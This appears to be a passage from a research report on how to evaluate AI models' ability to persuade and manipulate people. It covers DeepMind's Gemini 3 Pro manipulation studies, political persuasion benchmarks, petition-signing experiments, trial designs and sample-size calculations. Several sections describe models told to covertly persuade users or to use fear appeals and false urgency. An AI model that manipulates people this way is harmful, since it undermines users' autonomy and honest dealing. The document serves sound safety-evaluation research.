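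OpenAI says it has no tiers because monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. An unnamed safety researcher likewise told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. They are partly right, because only real use shows how many people a model reaches. But monitoring has no comparison group, so although it can reveal that someone is using a model to run an influence campaign, it can't show how many people changed their minds because of the campaign.

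Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers manipulation and describes a tiered system for evaluating models against each risk. It is separate from the company's voluntary safety policy.

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, the Act and the voluntary *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI both define manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Researchers can't ethically test for significant harm directly, because they would have to cause it, so they have to measure something milder and argue that it predicts significant harm.

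### How researchers test models now

Gausen, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes five kinds of test in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025). Evaluators can check whether a model refuses to manipulate people, let it talk to simulated users, have experts try to misuse it, study real chat logs, or run randomized trials with people. The first two are the most common because they are cheap enough to repeat often, but they show only what a model says. How persuasive an argument is also depends on who hears it, in what setting, and how many times.

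*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies in which Google DeepMind tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, investments and food supplements. One group read cards that argued mostly for one side. Two other groups talked to the model, which was secretly trying to persuade them. For one of these groups, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

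In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had those instructions, compared with 8.8% when it did not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to estimate a model's influence. It may still be worth doing, since trying to manipulate someone is wrong even when it fails.

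The model was most effective in the investment studies and least effective in the health ones, perhaps partly because the comparison group's health cards were unusually persuasive. Every group received some form of persuasion, so the results show how much more a conversation persuades than a one-sided leaflet, which is less than the conversation's full effect. Results differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or US, so a test in one country may be a poor predictor of results in another.

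In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models with the kind of short video campaigns already use, testing 19,145 people on two issues. On immigration, the chatbots raised support for a policy by an average of 20 percentage points, while a human advocate's video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points and the video by 5.9, although the video figure comes from an earlier study and was adjusted for differences between the participants.

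Comparing the conversations with campaign videos is useful because society already tolerates such videos. But the conversations lasted longer than the videos, and everyone had agreed to take part in one. The 2025 framework by Chen, Kalla and colleagues included the cost of getting voters to reply, which the new benchmark leaves out. Chen, Kalla and Le also measured only opinions, and only right after the conversation.

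The main experiments so far each cover part of what an evaluator would want to know:

| Experiment | Behaviour | Later follow-up | With and without personal data | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*) | Yes, with invented organizations and products | No | No | No |
| Seven models (Chen and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
| Political conversations (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | No | One month | Yes | No |
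| Covert persuasion about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | Hypothetical vote only | Weekly surveys for eight weeks | No | Yes, though paid |

### Do changed opinions lead to action?

The lack of behavioural outcomes may be the most serious gap. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to UK adults for an average of seven minutes about real petitions on topics such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and child poverty. Participants could then sign the petition with their name and email address, and the team counted only people who completed every step.

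In the first study, with 8,000 people, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points relative to a conversation about a neutral topic. In the second, with 9,950 people and newer models, it raised the share by 19.7 points. People in the second study also became 6.1 points more likely to direct a small donation to the organization behind the petition.

Support for the petition rose by only 0.15 SD in the second study. The effect on signatures was 19.7 percentage points, which is at least 0.39 SD because a yes-or-no outcome has an SD of at most 0.5. The two scales aren't perfectly comparable, but an evaluator who had asked only about opinions would have reported a much smaller effect than the one on signatures.

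Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether the versions of the chatbot that changed more opinions got more signatures, and found no evidence that they did. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few points, the 95% intervals are very wide, roughly −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a correlation harder to detect. So these results don't show that opinions and actions are unrelated.

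The results for individual strategies are better evidence that the strategy that changes opinions most may not be the one that gets the most people to act. Telling the model to give facts about the issue changed opinions most but increased signatures least, by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised them by 23.7. An evaluator who used opinion change to identify a model's most dangerous strategy would therefore have picked the one with the smallest effect on signatures.

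The conversations also changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signatures mainly among those who did. That makes sense, because supporters have little room to change their minds but may not have acted on their views. In the second study by Chen and colleagues, the model always argued against the participant's existing view. That design can detect people who change their minds, but it misses those who already agree and only need prompting to act.

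Signing a petition takes a minute, and these participants did it during a paid survey, where some may have signed to please the researchers. A higher-stakes action, such as moving one's savings, might follow a different pattern. Still, a test that measures only opinions is a weak basis for saying that a model can't change what people do, or for estimating what personal data adds. The gain of about 0.02 SD in political experiments was in opinions, and the petition experiments didn't compare personalized conversations with generic ones. Personal data could matter more for actions, for instance by helping a model work out what has stopped a supporter from acting.

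### A trial with five groups

The health trials suggest a design that could answer these questions. People would use a chatbot for their own purposes for several weeks, and the researchers would randomly assign them to five groups.

| Group | What the model does | Main comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | Answers normally | – | – |
| Generic | Argues for a view at random suitable moments, without a profile | No persuasion | Effect of persuasion itself |
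| Random profile | Does the same with another participant's profile | Generic | Effect of personalization that doesn't fit |
| True profile | Does the same with the person's own profile | Generic | Gain from personalization |
| Adaptive timing | Uses the person's own profile and chooses its moments | True profile | Gain from timing |

The main comparison is between the true-profile version and the generic version. Comparing the true profile only with a wrong one would count the harm of a mismatch as a benefit of personalization, as in some of the motive-matching studies. The random-profile group measures that harm separately. It also tests whether people respond to the mere appearance of personal attention. If they do, the random profile would beat the generic version even though its details are wrong.

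Each group should get the same amount of persuasion, because otherwise a difference between groups could come from one model arguing more. An easy way to match them is to pair each person in the adaptive-timing group with someone in the true-profile group. If the adaptive model raises the topic three times with one person, the other model raises it three times with that person's match, at suitable moments chosen at random. The researchers would also limit the length of each attempt and count its factual claims, since models that made more claims were more persuasive in earlier experiments.

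Holding the amount of persuasion equal is right for measuring skill, but it doesn't show how often a model would try to persuade people if there were no limit. A developer who wants to know a product's total effect should also run a version of the evaluation without one. In both cases, the researchers should record how many people each attempt reaches. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it.

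Developers could get some of this evidence more cheaply by testing features they already sell. For example, a company could randomly turn a chatbot's memory of past conversations on or off for volunteers, then measure whether the chatbot influences their choices more when it has memory. This would test personalization in the form people encounter it, but memory also makes a chatbot more useful, so it could change how much people use it.

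The trial should measure both opinions and an action, at the end and again at least a month later. Effects in earlier experiments shrank a lot over that time. Repeated contact can also change people in ways that a single session can't show. Gausen describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people in which participants sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Asking only how much they liked the chatbot would have missed their growing attachment.

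To measure detection, researchers can ask people at the end whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and of what. The no-persuasion group provides the false-alarm rate. If 30% of people in the covert groups say yes, compared with 25% in the no-persuasion group, hardly anyone noticed the persuasion. The team should also run the developer's monitoring software on the conversations, because a classifier may detect persuasion that users miss.

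Researchers can learn little from average effects about the few people who might be easiest to exploit, so the trial needs enough of them to analyse separately. Suppose the researchers suspect that lonely people, who make up 5% of volunteers, respond much more strongly. Detecting an effect of 0.36 SD among lonely people takes about 120 of them in each group, which means 2,400 volunteers per group without special recruitment. Screening people first and inviting more of the lonely ones is much cheaper, but works only for traits the researchers thought of beforehand. They can also search the data for unexpected patterns, but they would need to confirm them in new people.

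### Can researchers randomize inside a conversation?

Micro-randomized trials (MRTs), which randomize the same person many times, could lower the cost of such an evaluation. Each randomization happens at a decision point, which in a chatbot could be any moment when the topic fits naturally. The software would randomly choose between an ordinary reply, a generic argument and a personalized one, and measure what the person does next.

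In the basic-income experiment, people in the covert group had an average of 18 conversations with a possible opening for the topic. With 300 people, that makes 5,400 decision points. If the model argued at half of them, and everyone responded alike, the trial could detect an immediate effect of about 0.08 SD. An ordinary trial with one measurement per person would need roughly 5,000 people to detect the same effect.

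The method works best for outcomes that start afresh each time, such as whether someone follows a link or keeps chatting. It is much less suited to opinions, because a successful argument should change them lastingly. Suppose the first argument someone hears permanently shifts her opinion by 0.30 SD and later ones add nothing. By the second opening, half the participants have already heard an argument, and by the third, three-quarters have. Averaged over 18 openings, the estimated effect would be 0.03 SD, a ninth of the first argument's effect.

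Fading effects cause a different problem, because an argument that adds 0.03 SD for an hour looks the same in the next few minutes as one that adds it permanently. After nine arguments, the first kind will have left people where they started, while the second could have moved them by 0.27 SD. Distinguishing these cases requires both a follow-up and a group that received no persuasion.

Randomizing each reply within one conversation is harder still. If the model gives a personalized argument in its second reply and a generic one in its fourth, the personalized argument is still on the screen and the person may have revealed something in response to it, so the fourth reply no longer serves as a generic comparison.

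A better approach for opinions is to randomize by topic. Suppose 314 people each discuss ten unrelated policies, and the model has their profile for five of them, chosen at random. That gives 1,570 conversations with the profile and 1,570 without, about as many as an ordinary trial would need to detect a difference of 0.10 SD if 3,140 people had one conversation each. An argument about fishing quotas is unlikely to change anyone's view of railways. But someone who becomes suspicious in the third conversation may resist in the fourth, so the researchers should check whether the earlier conversations give the same result as the later ones. They would also need to switch off the chatbot's memory between topics.

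### How many people does it take?

For a trial that compares two equal groups once, the standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference in SD units. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

| True difference (SD) | People per group | An effect of about this size |
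|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 120 | One overt conversation about basic income |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | What remained of the one-sided social media conversation after three weeks |
| 0.08 | 2,450 | Gain from adaptation in PEARL and StayWell |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | Eight weeks of covert persuasion |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | Gain from personal data in political conversations |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many participants. A team that can easily show that a model is persuasive may need more than a hundred times as many participants to show that personal data makes it more persuasive, because the added effect can be much smaller.

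Asking for people's opinions beforehand reduces these numbers. If opinions before and after correlate at 0.8, the researchers need only 36% as many people (1 − 0.8²), or about 6,300 per group instead of 17,400. This helps less with actions such as signing a petition, which earlier opinions predict less well.

Small studies can still be informative about some claims. With 100 people per group, the 95% interval extends about 0.28 SD either side of the estimate. If a study this size finds no difference between personalized and generic conversations, it rules out that personal data doubles a conversation's effect of 0.36 SD. The more alarming warnings imply a gain of roughly that size. The study can't rule out a gain of 0.08 SD, or even 0.2 SD. If a study this size finds a statistically significant gain, its estimate will probably be too high.

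For a safety decision, the evaluator should decide in advance what gain would be worrying and then check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. The absence of a significant effect isn't enough, because a tiny study would almost always pass that test. If the limit is 0.10 SD and the true gain is 0.02 SD, the evaluator needs about 2,450 people per group to distinguish the two values, which are 0.08 SD apart.

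### Cost and consent

Single conversations are cheap to test. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their petition participants about £12 an hour, so a 20-minute session would cost about £4 per person. At that rate, participant payments for a two-group trial would total about £13,000 to detect a difference of 0.10 SD and £139,000 to detect one of 0.03 SD. Recruitment fees, computing and staff would be extra.

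Testing a model over weeks of ordinary use costs much more. Velez and colleagues paid up to $32 per person over their eight weeks. At that rate, with 2,450 people in each of the five groups, payments alone would be about $390,000. A large developer could afford that, but most universities couldn't, and few developers would want to wait two months before releasing a model. Chen and colleagues had to run a second study partly because a new generation of models came out shortly after they launched the first one. A sensible compromise is to test every major model in short conversations and run the long trial perhaps once a year, or when a company adds a feature such as memory or unprompted messages.

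Getting informed consent is difficult because people who know exactly what a chatbot will argue are likely to resist it. In the petition experiments, participants gave informed consent, but the model had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade them, and the team told them about the study afterwards. Google DeepMind's researchers used invented charities, funds and supplements, so nobody invested real savings or took an untested pill. At the end, they also showed participants an explanatory video and gave them a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood it.

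Participants in a long trial need more protection, since covert arguments could influence them for weeks before anyone tells them what happened. They could agree at the start that the chatbot may sometimes try to change their minds, without learning when or about what. The trial should use topics on which either opinion is reasonable, and participants should be able to leave without losing the money they have earned. The warning will make some of them more suspicious than ordinary users, so the trial will probably understate covert influence somewhat.

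The best way to test persuasion on vulnerable people is to persuade them to do something that would help them. A trial could measure whether a chatbot gets lonely people to call a friend, or gets people with debts to open their bills. If personal data greatly increased the chatbot's influence, that would be a warning sign. If it didn't, that would be only limited reassurance, because a chatbot that exploits people's fears may rely on weaknesses the trial didn't test.

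### Maximum ability or typical effect?

A good objection to measuring what a model does on average with ordinary instructions is that someone who wants to manipulate people will try many prompts, train the model further and keep whatever works. Safety tests in other areas therefore look for the most a model can do. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on them, and Google DeepMind says it tries to give models suitable extra tools and computing power during its tests.

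Testing a model with only one prompt can give misleading results. In the second study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 moved 20.4% of people to its side, relative to the placebo group, when simply told to persuade, but only 11.0% when told to rely on information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with the information prompt (20.3%) than with the plain one (17.4%). An evaluator who used only the information prompt would have concluded that Claude was nearly twice as persuasive as GPT-5, but with the plain prompt, GPT-5 was slightly more persuasive.

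So evaluators should search hard for effective prompts before the main trial, and put equal effort into the generic and personalized versions. Otherwise, a personalized prompt might beat a generic one only because the team developed it more carefully. Evaluators also have to test the winning prompt on new people. If a team tries eight equally good prompts on 1,000 people each, the top-scoring prompt will look about 0.045 SD better than it is, which is more than the gain from personal data in the political experiments.

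A model's maximum ability to persuade someone who has agreed to a conversation differs from the harm it can do, because even the best prompt won't persuade people who never reply. An evaluation should therefore report both the largest effect the team could produce when people were paying attention and the effect across everyone in ordinary use. The first matters most for deciding whether to restrict access to a model, and the second for estimating how much influence a particular product already has.

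Even a determined search for persuasive tactics will fall short of what a criminal could do, because ethical researchers won't threaten people, impersonate their relatives or drain their savings. A low persuasion score in their trials is therefore good evidence about honest arguments and mild deception, but much weaker evidence about fraud.
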